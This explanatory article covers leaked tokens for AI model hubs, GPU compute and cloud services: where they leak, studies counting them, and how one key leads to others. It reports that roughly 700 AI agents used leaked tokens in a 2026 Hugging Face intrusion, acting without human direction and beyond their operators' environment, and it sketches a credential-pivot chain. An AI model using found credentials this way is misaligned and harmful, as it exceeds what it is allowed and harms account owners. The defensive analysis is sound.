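# Leaked tokens on AI model hubs and serverless compute, and how AI agents can use them to reach other accounts

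## Tokens, model hubs and serverless compute

An access token is a string of characters that lets a program use an online service as the token's owner. People who build AI systems collect many tokens, including separate ones for downloading models, renting graphics processors, and using cloud storage, code services and paid models. Tokens often end up in public code or shared files, where strangers can copy them. In 2026, some of those strangers were AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps.

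A token is a credential, which is any secret, such as a password, that proves identity to a computer system. Developers also say "API token" or "API key", after the application programming interface, the part of a service that other programs use. Informally, people call all of these keys.

Logging in to a well-protected account takes a password and a second factor, typically a code from a phone. An unattended program can't supply that code, so a person logs in once with both factors and creates a token. From then on, the program presents only the token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives the standard definition of such a "bearer token": anyone who holds it can use it in any way that any other holder can, without giving further proof.

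The second factor therefore protects the creation of the token but not its later use. Changing the password may not help either, according to *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Even the service provider can struggle to spot the abuse, because the requests look like ordinary automated work.

Some keys are not bearer tokens in the strict sense. *Manage access keys for IAM users*, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that AWS keys have two parts, an identifier and a secret, which programs use to sign their requests. Programs don't have to send the secret over the network. This makes little difference when a file leaks, because the two parts are usually stored together, and AWS's *Secure access keys* states that anyone who has them has the owner's level of access. Customers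 can require a second factor for particularly sensitive operations, but they have to set that up themselves.

How much harm a leaked token can do depends partly on how long it works. A short-lived credential is one that a service issues for one job and that expires within minutes or hours. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard, for example, lasts 3,600 seconds. Many keys in daily use last much longer. AWS's long-term keys work until somebody revokes them, or cancels them by hand. The code-hosting site GitHub allows tokens with no expiry date, according to its *Managing your personal access tokens*, though it removes any that nobody has used for a year. AWS reports that exposed long-term keys are the most common way in among the incidents its customer response team sees. This suggests that long-term keys cause serious problems, though data from one cloud's customers is limited evidence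 about other services.

A credential also has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token for the company's site. A read token gives read access to every repository, public or private, that belongs to its owner or to an organisation the owner has joined. A write token also allows changes to anything its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner picks, which can be a single model. According to Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026), the site has also offered ready-made settings, ranging from "Read-Only" to "Full Access", since July 2026.

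A GitHub token can never do more than its owner can, but the older "classic" type can reach the owner's personal repositories and those of every organisation the owner has access to. A classic token that a researcher made for a hobby project may therefore give access to an employer's private code. GitHub recommends the fine-grained type. That type can't yet reach several organisations at once, or contribute to a public project whose members don't include the owner, so some people keep broad tokens for practical reasons.

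Some tokens belong to service accounts, which are accounts used by software rather than by a person, for instance to put each new version of a program online automatically. Modal, a company that rents out computing for AI work, offers these accounts as "service users". According to Modal's *Service Users*, a new service user starts with no access, and an administrator grants it a limited role where it needs one. But its tokens are long-lived and stay in automated systems around the clock.

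### Where models live and where they run

A model hub is a website where people publish and download AI models, datasets and small applications. The best known is Hugging Face, which says it hosts over two million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million applications, which it calls Spaces. Each is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. Most visitors only download things, but companies also keep private models on the hub, Spaces run live code, and the site offers storage and computing jobs. Programs also use hub tokens to call models that outside companies run through the hub.

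Training a model, or running one for visitors, usually takes graphics processors (GPUs) that few small teams own. Many rent them as serverless compute: computing by the second, where the provider starts and stops the machines and the customer supplies only code. (There are servers, of course. The customer just never deals with them.)

On Modal, the customer writes a Python function and specifies in the code what it needs, such as eight GPUs and certain software libraries. When a request comes in, Modal takes less than a second to start a container, an isolated environment holding the code and its libraries. The container processes the request, and Modal returns the result. If more requests arrive while that container is busy, Modal automatically starts more. Once the requests stop, it gradually shuts them all down, so an idle project costs nothing. A single run can last five minutes by default,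 or up to 24 hours if the customer raises the limit.

Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* lists an H100, a GPU common in AI work, at $0.001192 a second, or about $4.29 an hour. Running a hundred of them for a day would cost roughly $10,300. Modal checks each call against the customer's token and its permissions, so the customer's own code doesn't have to check anything. Modal's *Introduction* notes that using a GPU requires a valid payment method on file, so a token that can start GPUs is tied to an account that can be charged. The service adds containers automatically as demand grows, even when a thief is using the token. Customers can cap the number of containers, but they may not think to do so.

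### One small project and its six keys

A hypothetical developer wants a model that answers questions about old sewing machines. The developer plans to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on a few hundred scanned manuals, and then put it online.

The developer needs a hub token to download the base model, because its makers release it only to people who have asked for permission. Uploading the finished model requires a hub token with write access. The code is stored on GitHub, which requires its own token, and the scans are in AWS storage, which requires a pair of keys. Training runs on Modal, which issues another token. The developer also pays for calls to a large commercial model to produce practice questions, using an API key from the model's maker. The last credential is for Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker that records the settings and results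 of each training run so that the developer can compare them.

There is nothing exotic in this list. fal's *Secrets*, from another company that hosts AI applications, puts hub tokens, database addresses and outside API keys among the things most such applications need. With broad settings, the six reach this far:

| Credential | Account behind it | What its holder may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub token | Hugging Face | Private models and datasets of the developer and of any organisation the developer belongs to; with write permission, the power to alter them |
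| Code repository token | GitHub | Code in the developer's own account and in every organisation open to the developer |
| Cloud storage key | AWS | Whatever the developer's cloud user may touch, which can go well beyond the scans |
| GPU provider token | Modal | Machines at the developer's expense, and other keys stored with the project |
| Model API key | The commercial model's maker | Paid model calls |
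| Experiment tracker key | Weights & Biases | Records of training runs, and any files saved with them |

Developers usually keep these keys in one plain-text file named ".env". Modal's *Secrets* describes how Modal can turn such a file into a stored "Secret", which can hold many keys. When the developer's function starts, Modal passes the keys to it as environment variables, which are named values that a program can read while it runs. This is much better than writing keys into the code, but anyone who copies the .env file has all six, and malicious code that gets into the running container may be able to read every key there. The GPU account also stores the keys to the other five accounts, so someone with its token could reach those accounts too.

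If the developer uploads the file to a public repository by mistake, anyone can read all six. Lasso Security, a start-up that sells protection for language models, found 1,681 exposed hub tokens in one search, according to The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure*.

Developers also leave copies of tokens in places without realizing it. Logging in to the hub from a command line saves a token on the machine, and Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* explains that this token expires but renews automatically as long as the owner keeps using it. Intel's *Security* describes how a developer who gives a container access to the whole Hugging Face folder, in order to share the downloaded models, also shares the login token inside it. The container then acts as that developer, even though the developer never set a token for it. As colleagues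 and projects are added, soon nobody has a full list of which keys exist and where, a condition called credential sprawl.

### From one account to the next

An account opened with a leaked key may hold nothing of interest but still provide a way into another account. Using access to one system or account to gain access to others is called lateral movement. MITRE describes it as moving through several systems and accounts to reach a target, sometimes with legitimate credentials, which can attract less notice than an intruder's own tools. MITRE is describing a single organisation's network, but the same idea applies to AI projects, whose accounts often belong to half a dozen different companies.

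Email is the simplest example of how a token for one account can expose others, and the attack doesn't require AI. A thief with a token that can read someone's mailbox can request password resets on the victim's other services and read the reset messages as they arrive. As MITRE points out, this gives the thief access to every service that relies on that address, or at least to those that don't require a second factor.

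In the sewing-machine project, a thief might start with the GPU token, find the GitHub token among the stored keys, and use it to open the private code of the developer's employer, which may contain more keys. The thief doesn't have to bypass any security, because each account opens with a valid key.

Software did some of this before AI agents. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program in MITRE's catalogue, used stolen tokens for npm, a public library of software packages, to list and update the packages in compromised accounts. Such a program follows steps its author set in advance, so it can't use a token for a service the author didn't anticipate.

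### When an AI agent finds the key

An agent can look up how an unfamiliar service works, try something, read the error message and try something else. Many copies of it can do this at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one found key in a hundred gives useful access and that each takes half an hour to check. A person would spend 50 hours per success and would probably give up. Fifty agents working in parallel at the same pace would need one hour. The real numbers will vary widely, but keys that weren't worth a person's time can become worth trying. The research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

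AI agents also make it easier to try again after a failure. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise, which it estimates would take humans about 20 hours. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Newer models do better. A human crew that lost 20 hours on each of seven failures would think hard about an eighth try, but whoever runs an agent can just restart it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) makes the same point from the victim's side, noting that such tools reduce the resources needed for a broad and patient campaign. Failed attempts on a live service do leave traces in its logs, though, and enough of them may get the key cancelled.

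An AI agent can also use a leaked key without a person choosing each step or even wanting the key used. OpenAI, which ran the July agents, wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that such systems can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and that its own systems had divided the work among themselves. Because OpenAI is describing its own failure, the statement is easier to believe than most corporate claims about what AI can do.

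A leaked key gives an agent only the permissions the key already has, such as read-only access, so what the agent gains depends on which keys it finds. It may gain compute, meaning machines to run code on or paid calls to other models, billed to the key's owner. Or it may gain entry to other accounts and the data, permissions and keys they hold. Each can lead to the other, since an agent can use a rented machine to work outside the environment its operators set up for it, and the next account may contain the key to more machines.

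## Where keys leak and how many have been found

Developers publish keys by accident, usually while sharing something else, such as a program, a dataset or a demo, so collecting them doesn't require breaking into anything. Security companies and university researchers have searched many of the places where this happens and counted the keys they found. Most of the companies sell products that detect leaked keys, so they benefit from reporting large counts. Their numbers can still be right, but it's worth checking how each company counted.

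### The 2023 search for hub tokens

In November 2023, Lasso Security counted 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens exposed on GitHub and Hugging Face. According to *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023), the company searched both sites for strings that looked like tokens, then checked each one with Hugging Face, which reported whether it worked, who owned it and what it permitted.

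Together, the leaked tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, 77 of them for an organisation's account. Lasso had full access to the accounts behind the Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia model families, and proved it by creating a model repository called "test" in Meta's account. It could also alter 14 datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and copy more than ten thousand private models.

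Lasso also tried a type of organisation token that Hugging Face had already retired. These tokens could no longer change anything, but they could still read data. Hugging Face's software library blocked logins with them, but the library runs on the user's machine, where the user can edit out the block. Lasso used one of these tokens to download a private Microsoft model. An owner who had heard that the tokens were retired could reasonably have thought a leaked one was harmless. Hugging Face closed the gap after Lasso reported it.

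Lasso had a product to sell, but its evidence is strong because it counted only tokens that had passed a test. Still, the 2023 count is a poor guide to how many hub tokens are exposed today. Many owners cancelled their tokens as soon as they heard about the exposure, and Hugging Face said it was working with GitHub and others to keep valid tokens out of public code, according to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*.

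### Code repositories and their history

Developers often paste a key into a program while trying something out, meaning to remove it later. They may also upload the .env file with everything else. Deleting the key from the code afterwards doesn't help much, because anyone who can read the repository can also read its earlier versions. Forks, the copies other people make of a repository, may also keep those versions.

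In *How Bad Can It Git*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) monitored new public code on GitHub for nearly six months and searched a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. Although they looked only for private key files and keys to 11 major platforms, they found leaks in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new leaks appearing every day.

The largest recent count is in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning and monitors public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. In 2025 the company found 28,649,024 new credentials there, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%, including 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Leaks of keys for Weights & Biases, the experiment tracker in the sewing-machine project, roughly doubled. Leaks of Hugging Face tokens stayed about level.

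Some of the 81% rise may come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says it now attributes some keys to a named provider that it would previously have put in a general category. It reran its improved filter for false alarms on data back to 2021, but doesn't say whether it also searched the older data for all the newly covered kinds of key.

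The filter alone lowered GitGuardian's total for 2024 from the 23.8 million reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) to about 21 million. Comparing the 2025 total with the old figure would give growth of roughly 20% instead of 34%.

Public commits also grew by 43% in 2025, faster than the leaks did. AppSec Santa's *Secrets Sprawl Statistics* calculates that detections fell from about 1.58 per hundred commits to 1.48, and sensibly treats this small change as noise. On these figures, the average commit was no more likely to leak a key than in 2024.

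GitGuardian found at least one key in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025. Its figure for the previous year was 4.61%, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). In *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found keys in 24.78% of 4,280 GitHub repositories. But they had chosen from the most popular projects on the site, with an average of about 720 files each, and larger projects have more places for a key to end up.

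Zhou and colleagues also followed packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software, from one version to the next. About 86% of packages kept their exposed keys in new versions, and only 4% removed any. This suggests most of the developers didn't know the keys were there.

In its *Exposure Report* of November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, excluding a few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz searched old versions, deleted forks and the logs of automated jobs, as well as repositories that employees had published under their own names. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, so the key presumably came from something a member had published. At another company, a hub token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models.

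Wiz doesn't say how many keys it found or how it verified them. Its 65% figure shows that leaks are common even at well-funded AI companies. It can't be compared with GitGuardian's 5.6%, because a company with hundreds of repositories counts toward the 65% if just one of them contains a leaked key.

### Notebooks and configuration files

A notebook is a document where a programmer runs short blocks of code and sees each result underneath. Notebooks are common in AI work, and they save the results along with the code. Suppose the sewing-machine developer prints the hub token to check that it loaded, then deletes that line without running the block again. The token stays in the saved output, and a colleague who reviews only the code won't notice it.

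Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* calls notebooks a "secrets goldmine". Wiz scanned public code for a month, and four of the five most common kinds of key it found belonged to AI services. When it later searched AI companies, it found keys from LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, in notebooks, ordinary code and .env files. These findings show that notebooks are a good place to look for keys, but not how likely a given notebook is to contain one.

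Configuration files tell a program how to run and what to connect to, so developers put keys in them. AI agents use a new kind of configuration file for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools. Each connection may need a key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different keys in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when tested. Setup guides for some popular MCP tools tell people to write the key directly into the file, so developers who follow them may publish the key with the rest of the project.

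Agent skills, which are sets of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, are harder to scan. A key in a skill can appear within an ordinary English sentence, or a program can print it into the text that the model reads (*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). Existing scanners look mainly for keys written as values in code and don't cover these cases, so the published counts probably miss some leaked keys.

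### Web pages, datasets and training corpora

A website sends code to every visitor's browser, and any key in that code is public. Web archives then copy the key along with the page. AI developers use these archives as training corpora, the collections of text from which language models learn. The copies remain even if the website's owner later removes the key.

The main count comes from Truffle Security, which makes a scanner called TruffleHog. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports on the company's scan of the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a free web archive. That edition has 2.67 billion pages. Truffle Security found 11,908 credentials that still worked, meaning that the service accepted them. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

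Truffle Security searched Common Crawl because DeepSeek and many others train on it. It had no access to DeepSeek's private training data, so the report's title is a little misleading. Developers may also filter the archive before using it. The scan found working keys in a common source of training text, but it doesn't show that any model memorised one.

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) criticises this count for two reasons. The count could be too low because Common Crawl stores only what a server first sends, and so misses keys that arrive later, as the page loads. It may also be too high because it includes keys that are safe to publish, which some services issue for use on web pages.

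Demir and colleagues searched September 2025 records of about 10 million websites, captured as they appear in a real browser. They tested keys for 14 services where a thief could do serious damage, such as cloud providers, payment companies and OpenAI, and found 1,748 that worked, including 181 OpenAI keys and 283 AWS keys. The keys were on 9,804 websites, including those of banks and public-safety services. Most were in JavaScript, the code that runs in the visitor's browser. Often a key appeared only in the version that developers' tools build for the live site, so a scan of the original source code would miss it.

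The university researchers also used TruffleHog. They found 1,748 keys, while Truffle Security found 11,908, but the two groups searched different material for different keys, so their results don't contradict each other.

Datasets on model hubs can contain keys from the code, web pages or logs used to build them. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion found 14 tokens in a public dataset. It's hard to say how unusual that dataset was, because Lasso gave no separate figure for datasets in its 2023 search of Hugging Face, and the Common Crawl scan covered only one corpus.

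### Container images and hosted apps

A container image is the package from which a service starts a container. Besides the program, it often contains whatever else was in the project folder when the developer built it, including the .env file and any keys in it. Developers usually build on top of an existing image, so keys left in one image can end up in many others.

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns and Decker, 2023) analysed 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the best-known public collection, and material from 8,076 private registries. It found secrets in 8.5% of the images, a total of 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets. A private key is a secret file that a server or a person uses to prove their identity. Many of the leaked keys were in use, since the researchers found 275,269 machines on the internet that identified themselves with one.

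GitGuardian's more recent figure is higher. In 2025 it searched registries that their owners had accidentally left open on the web, and found keys in 18% of the images. Of about 23,000 credentials, 15% worked. But people who leave a registry open may also be careless with keys, so these images may not be typical of container images in general.

*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant academic study for model hubs. The researchers collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. All three sites let people publish AI applications for others to try, and Hugging Face's Spaces made up most of the sample. The researchers searched the apps' source code and any container images they could download.

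Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 apps, or about one app in 200. Private keys were the most common type, with 662. There were also 145 Alibaba Cloud keys and 125 Hugging Face tokens. Most were in source code, even though Hugging Face already scans its repositories for keys. Gu and colleagues don't report testing whether the tokens still worked. Their count of 125 Hugging Face tokens isn't directly comparable with Lasso's 1,681, because Lasso also searched GitHub and counted only tokens that worked when tested.

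Container images can spread one key to many apps. In one leak, the image of an official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's own account. The same token was in the images of 76 other apps.

Storing a key properly doesn't always keep it private. Hugging Face lets developers of Spaces store keys separately from their code, much as Modal does. But an app can still print a key into its log, the record of what it does, and the researchers found that outsiders could read the logs of public Spaces. Their software flagged 936 apps that might be printing stored keys. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. If the rest leaked at the same rate, the total would be about 175. False alarms included apps that printed only the first few characters of a key.

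Visitors' keys can leak too. Some apps ask each visitor for an API key so that the developer doesn't have to pay for the model. The study found 138 apps that logged credentials visitors had typed in. The count is approximate because the researchers used a language model to infer each input field's purpose from its name and label.

Intruders can also attack a hub's store of user keys. In 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces secrets and told affected users to replace them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that this doesn't prove intruders took or used every key. The incident also provides no figure to compare with the other counts.

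### Paste sites, chats and agents' posts

Developers who get stuck often share an error message or code through a paste site, which turns any text into a public web page. Any key in the text becomes public too. There is little evidence about leaks on paste sites. The closest is Wiz's study of AI companies, which included gists, GitHub's version of pastes. Wiz mentions keys in gists but doesn't say how many it found.

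People also paste keys into workplace chats and support tickets, particularly when something is broken and they need help fast. Of the leaks inside organisations that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% were only in these kinds of tools. The public can't normally read these messages, but an intruder with an employee's account can.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post publicly, and found 572 strings formatted like API keys, posted by 101 agents. At least one looked like an Anthropic key. The study reports only that the strings match the format of a key, so some may be examples or convincing fakes made up by a language model.

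### Why the counts can't be added up

| Source | What it searched | What it found | Did the keys work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado, Lasso Security | GitHub and Hugging Face, November 2023 | 1,681 hub tokens | Yes, all tested |
| Dahlmanns and Decker | Container images, published 2023 | 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets | Many private keys were in use |
| Leon, Truffle Security | Common Crawl, December 2024 | 11,908 credentials | Yes, all tested |
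| GitGuardian | New public GitHub commits, 2025 | 28,649,024 credentials, 1,275,105 of them for AI services | Not shown for all |
| GitGuardian | MCP files on public GitHub, 2025 | 24,008 keys | 2,117 did |
| Demir and colleagues | About 10 million websites, September 2025 | 1,748 keys for 14 services | Yes, all tested |
| Wiz | Companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, 2025 | Leaks at 65% of companies | Described as verified |
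| Gu and colleagues | 972,546 hosted apps, 2024 to 2025 | 3,418 tokens | No test reported |

Adding these numbers together would mix working keys with strings that only look like keys. Demir and colleagues had about 2 million candidates before testing. About 1.9 million looked like GitHub tokens, but only 119 of those worked, or about one in 16,000. The scanner looked for 40-character strings, which websites also use for many harmless purposes, such as tracking visits. Other services use more distinctive key formats. For Telegram, a messaging service, 85% of the candidates worked, compared with 18% for OpenAI. Most of the remaining OpenAI candidates were probably real keys that someone had already cancelled.

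GitGuardian's count of 28.6 million is less rough than that. The company runs an extra check on the kinds of key that produce many false alarms, but it counts more distinctive kinds by their format alone, so the total includes keys that nobody has shown to work. The tokens that Gu and colleagues found are probably mostly genuine, since about 91% of what their scanner flagged was real when Zhou and colleagues tested it. However, some will have expired or been cancelled.

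Counts of keys confirmed by testing are usually too low. A test finds only keys that work that day, and researchers can test a key only where the service offers a safe way to check it. Demir and colleagues saw 557 types of credential and tested 14.

Another problem is that the same key can be counted more than once. In late 2025, a new version of Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading program mentioned earlier, collected keys from developers' computers and from machines that build software automatically. GitGuardian examined what it had taken from 6,943 of these machines and found 294,842 copies of keys but only 33,185 different ones, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Counts within a single study can also overlap. Gu and colleagues' counts for source code and container images add up to 3,881, but they found only 3,418 different tokens, so some were in more than one place. If a key is in a GitHub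 repository, a container image and Common Crawl, three research teams might each count it.

Researchers cannot inspect most private repositories, but GitGuardian found keys in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, nearly six times the public rate. People seem to be less careful when they think nobody outside can see their code. However, GitGuardian can monitor internal repositories only where an organisation gives it access, and organisations that pay for scanning may differ from the rest. In an academic study at one company, Zhou and colleagues also found 858 exposed secrets in seven projects. They asked the developers about 104 of them, and 38 were valid.

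The GitHub totals for 2025, the count for AI services, the MCP figures and the result for leading AI companies come only from vendors. So do the Common Crawl and Lasso counts, although for those two the vendors tested every key. University researchers have independently found large numbers of keys in code, websites, container images and hosted apps, though some members of the teams led by Gu and Zhou work for QI-ANXIN, a Chinese security company. It's therefore well established that leaks are common, but the exact totals, and especially the growth rates, are much less certain.

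### Do AI coding tools leak more keys?

Truffle Security noticed that language models often tell developers to write keys directly into their code. Leon suggests, plausibly, that the models learned this from the many examples on the web, where keys that no longer work have the same effect on the models as working ones. The company didn't test that explanation.

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* found keys in 6.4% of public repositories that used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which was 40% above the average for all public repositories. Copilot may not be the cause, because the average includes abandoned experiments and folders of notes, while people who use an assistant are probably building working programs, which need keys.

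For 2025 the company looked instead at commits made with one tool, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It identified these commits by a line that names Claude as co-author. Across the year, 3.2% of them leaked a key, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 keys per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by humans alone. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for humans.

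These figures are inconsistent, because a yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than the worst month, which was 3.1%. GitGuardian must have calculated them differently, but it doesn't explain how. The monthly series is more useful because it shows the change over time, but the doubling in GitGuardian's summary deserves some caution.

Commit size explains part of the gap. From April, commits made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as the others, so twice as many leaks works out to roughly the same rate per line. Some of the extra leaks may also reflect inexperience, if beginners were more likely to use Claude Code. According to GitGuardian's *AI Secrets Spread Fast*, 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. The human group can also include AI-assisted commits, since a developer can use an AI tool and leave no co-author line. That would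 make the two groups look more alike than they are.

A fairer comparison would give similar developers similar tasks, with and without the tool. GitGuardian only observed what people chose to do. Its data also stop in December 2025, and the models behind these tools have changed a lot since then. GitGuardian suggests that a better model, released in September 2025, may have helped lower the rate. That is possible, but the users and their projects were also changing.

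A tool that helps people publish more code will also lead them to publish more keys, even if its commits leak keys at the same rate as human commits. Commits that named Claude Code rose from 22 in January 2025 to 2.16 million in December. At 13 keys per 1,000 commits, the December commits would contain about 28,000 keys.

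## What a leaked key lets its holder do

The damage from a leaked key depends on what the key permits, how long it works, and which other credentials its holder can read. The last factor is easy to overlook because it depends on which other credentials the owner has stored in the account, and the owner may add more long after the key has leaked.

### Hugging Face tokens

A thief with a read token can copy everything the token's owner can see on Hugging Face, including the code of private Spaces. The thief may also be able to run models at the owner's expense, because Hugging Face lists inference (running a model on new input) among the uses of a read token.

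With a write token, a thief could also replace model or dataset files that other people download. Spaces carry a further risk because they are running programs. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, the site rebuilds and restarts a Space whenever someone saves a change to its code, and gives the running app the keys its owner has stored. Anyone who can change the code can make the app read those keys, even though Hugging Face hides them on the settings page once they are entered and leaves them out when another user duplicates the Space.

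HexDocs' *HuggingfaceClient.Hub.Spaces*, the manual for a software library, shows that programs can also order paid hardware for a Space. The most expensive option on Hugging Face's list, eight L40S GPUs, costs $23.50 an hour, or $564 a day. A token from a free account is probably worth less to a thief, since free accounts can host at most two Spaces that run code on the site's machines.

A fine-grained token has whichever permissions its owner ticks, and the long list can confuse people. In *What boxes to check to access hugging face tokens*, a thread on the company's forum, a beginner asks which ones to choose. Someone replies, "When you're not sure, use Read token," and suggests leaving the separate boxes for writing and billing empty. A Read token usually works, but it opens every private repository the beginner has. A fine-grained token can also be very broad if its owner picks the "Full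 Access" preset.

| | Read token | Write token | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private models and datasets | Download all that the owner can see | Also change those the owner can change | Only the ones the owner picks |
| Spaces | Read the code | Change the code, and through it read the stored keys | Depends on the permissions |
| Paid model calls | Yes | Yes | If the owner allows inference |
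| Paid hardware for Spaces | No, since it can't change settings | Probably, for Spaces the owner controls | Depends on the permissions |

Hugging Face said in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) that it planned to retire read and write tokens "in the near future", as soon as fine-grained tokens could do everything the older types could. More than two years later, in August 2026, its documentation still offered both older types. Organisations accept them by default, though administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can require fine-grained tokens.

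### Tokens and running code on Modal

Modal issues API tokens, which let a program deploy code and start machines, and proxy tokens, which let an outside program call functions the customer has put on the web. Modal says the two aren't interchangeable. A thief with a proxy token for the sewing-machine project could ask the model questions and add to the developer's bill, but couldn't upload new code. An API token would let the thief upload code as well as use the model and add to the bill.

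A token's reach also depends on how the customer has set up the account, which Modal calls a workspace. A workspace can contain several environments, such as one for experiments and one for the live service. Modal's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes how a customer can restrict an environment so that people and service users need a role in it. A Viewer can see the environment's logs and settings, and a Contributor can change everything. Even a Viewer might find a key if a program has printed one into a log, as Gu and colleagues found on Spaces. Restricting an environment requires a Team or Enterprise plan, so a hobbyist may not have the option.

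Without these roles, a proxy token works for every web function in the workspace. If a customer turns the roles on, new proxy tokens work only in the environments the customer chooses. But if the customer later turns the roles off, those tokens start working across the whole workspace, including any that leaked months earlier.

Code running on Modal has some access even if nobody gives it a token. Modal says a running task can reach objects in its own environment and in any other unrestricted environment. The task can normally use a function that looks up stored Secrets by name. This suggests that code given only one key by its developer may be able to get others.

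Modal's *Run untrusted code with Restricted Functions* describes a setting that prevents a function from using Modal's resources or internal APIs and from calling other functions. The customer has to turn it on for each function. A function without it presumably has all of this access, so an intruder who gets into one may not need to steal a Modal token.

### Roles and temporary credentials in large clouds

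Large clouds such as AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure let customers give permissions to machines as well as people. On AWS, the customer creates a role, which is a named set of permissions, and attaches it to the machine. Google Cloud uses a service account for this, and Azure uses a managed identity.

A program on the machine can then ask the cloud for a temporary credential with those permissions, so the developer doesn't have to store a permanent key there that could leak. A stolen temporary credential normally stops working within hours. But an intruder who can run code on the machine can keep requesting new ones until they lose that access.

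To use Hugging Face's file storage, a program presents its hub token and receives a separate storage token with only the access the hub token already had. Cloud customers, however, can let a key with few permissions take on a role with many more, so anyone assessing a leaked cloud key has to check which roles it can take on as well as its own permissions.

Teams also share roles, which can extend the damage to people who never saw the key. The British Ministry of Justice's *ABAC resource restrictions* describes the problem on the ministry's own cloud platform. The ministry normally gives each application a separate account, where a broad role affects only that application. In an account that several teams used, the same role would have let each team act on the others' resources. A thief with one team's credentials would have had the same reach. (A shared administrative key also played a part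 in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.)

### Why running code can read every key it receives

Hosting services generally protect stored keys well until the program starts. According to fal's *Manage secrets securely*, fal encrypts keys and never displays them again. Cerebrium, which also hosts AI applications, decrypts them only when the program runs, according to its *Using Secrets*. But the program needs the real key to log in to anything, so the service then has to provide it in readable form, usually as an environment variable.

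Any part of a program can read all of the program's environment variables. If the program starts another program, that one gets a copy of them too, unless the developer prevents it. So in the sewing-machine project, a library installed to draw charts could read the AWS key as easily as the code that fetches the scans can. Code that a language model writes could also read the key if the developer's program runs it.

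Hiding the keys from people doesn't change this. On the coding platform Replit, members of an organisation who aren't owners can't view the values of stored keys, but Replit says they can still get the values by printing the environment variables.

Isolating code doesn't protect keys stored in the same space either. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and programs for other companies, offers sandboxes where customers can run code they don't trust, isolated from other customers and from the rest of their own systems. It tells customers to assume that such code will use every file and credential it can reach. Running the code under a separate user account within the sandbox doesn't keep it away from files, because every process there has administrator powers.

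Static Spaces are plain web pages with no program running on a server, so Hugging Face makes their stored values available to JavaScript in the visitor's browser. Its documentation says this applies to secrets as well as ordinary settings. Anyone who opens a public static Space can therefore read a key that its developer stored as a "secret".

Developers have some control over which keys a program receives. On Modal, they attach each Secret to particular functions, and Modal suggests splitting keys into smaller Secrets that several functions can reuse. The sewing-machine developer could give the training function only the hub token and the AWS key. Loading the whole .env file takes less thought but gives every function all six keys.

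### How one key leads to the next

Suppose the sewing-machine developer now builds a demo on a Space that sends visitors' questions to the model running on Modal. The demo needs only a proxy token, but the developer stores the Modal API token, which is already in the .env file. Later, the hub token with write access leaks.

```
Hub token with write access
   |  can change the demo's code, which receives the demo's keys
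   v
Modal API token
   |  can run code that receives the keys stored on Modal
   v
GitHub token, AWS keys, model API key, tracker key
   |  the GitHub token opens the employer's repositories
   v
The employer's private code, and any keys left in it
```

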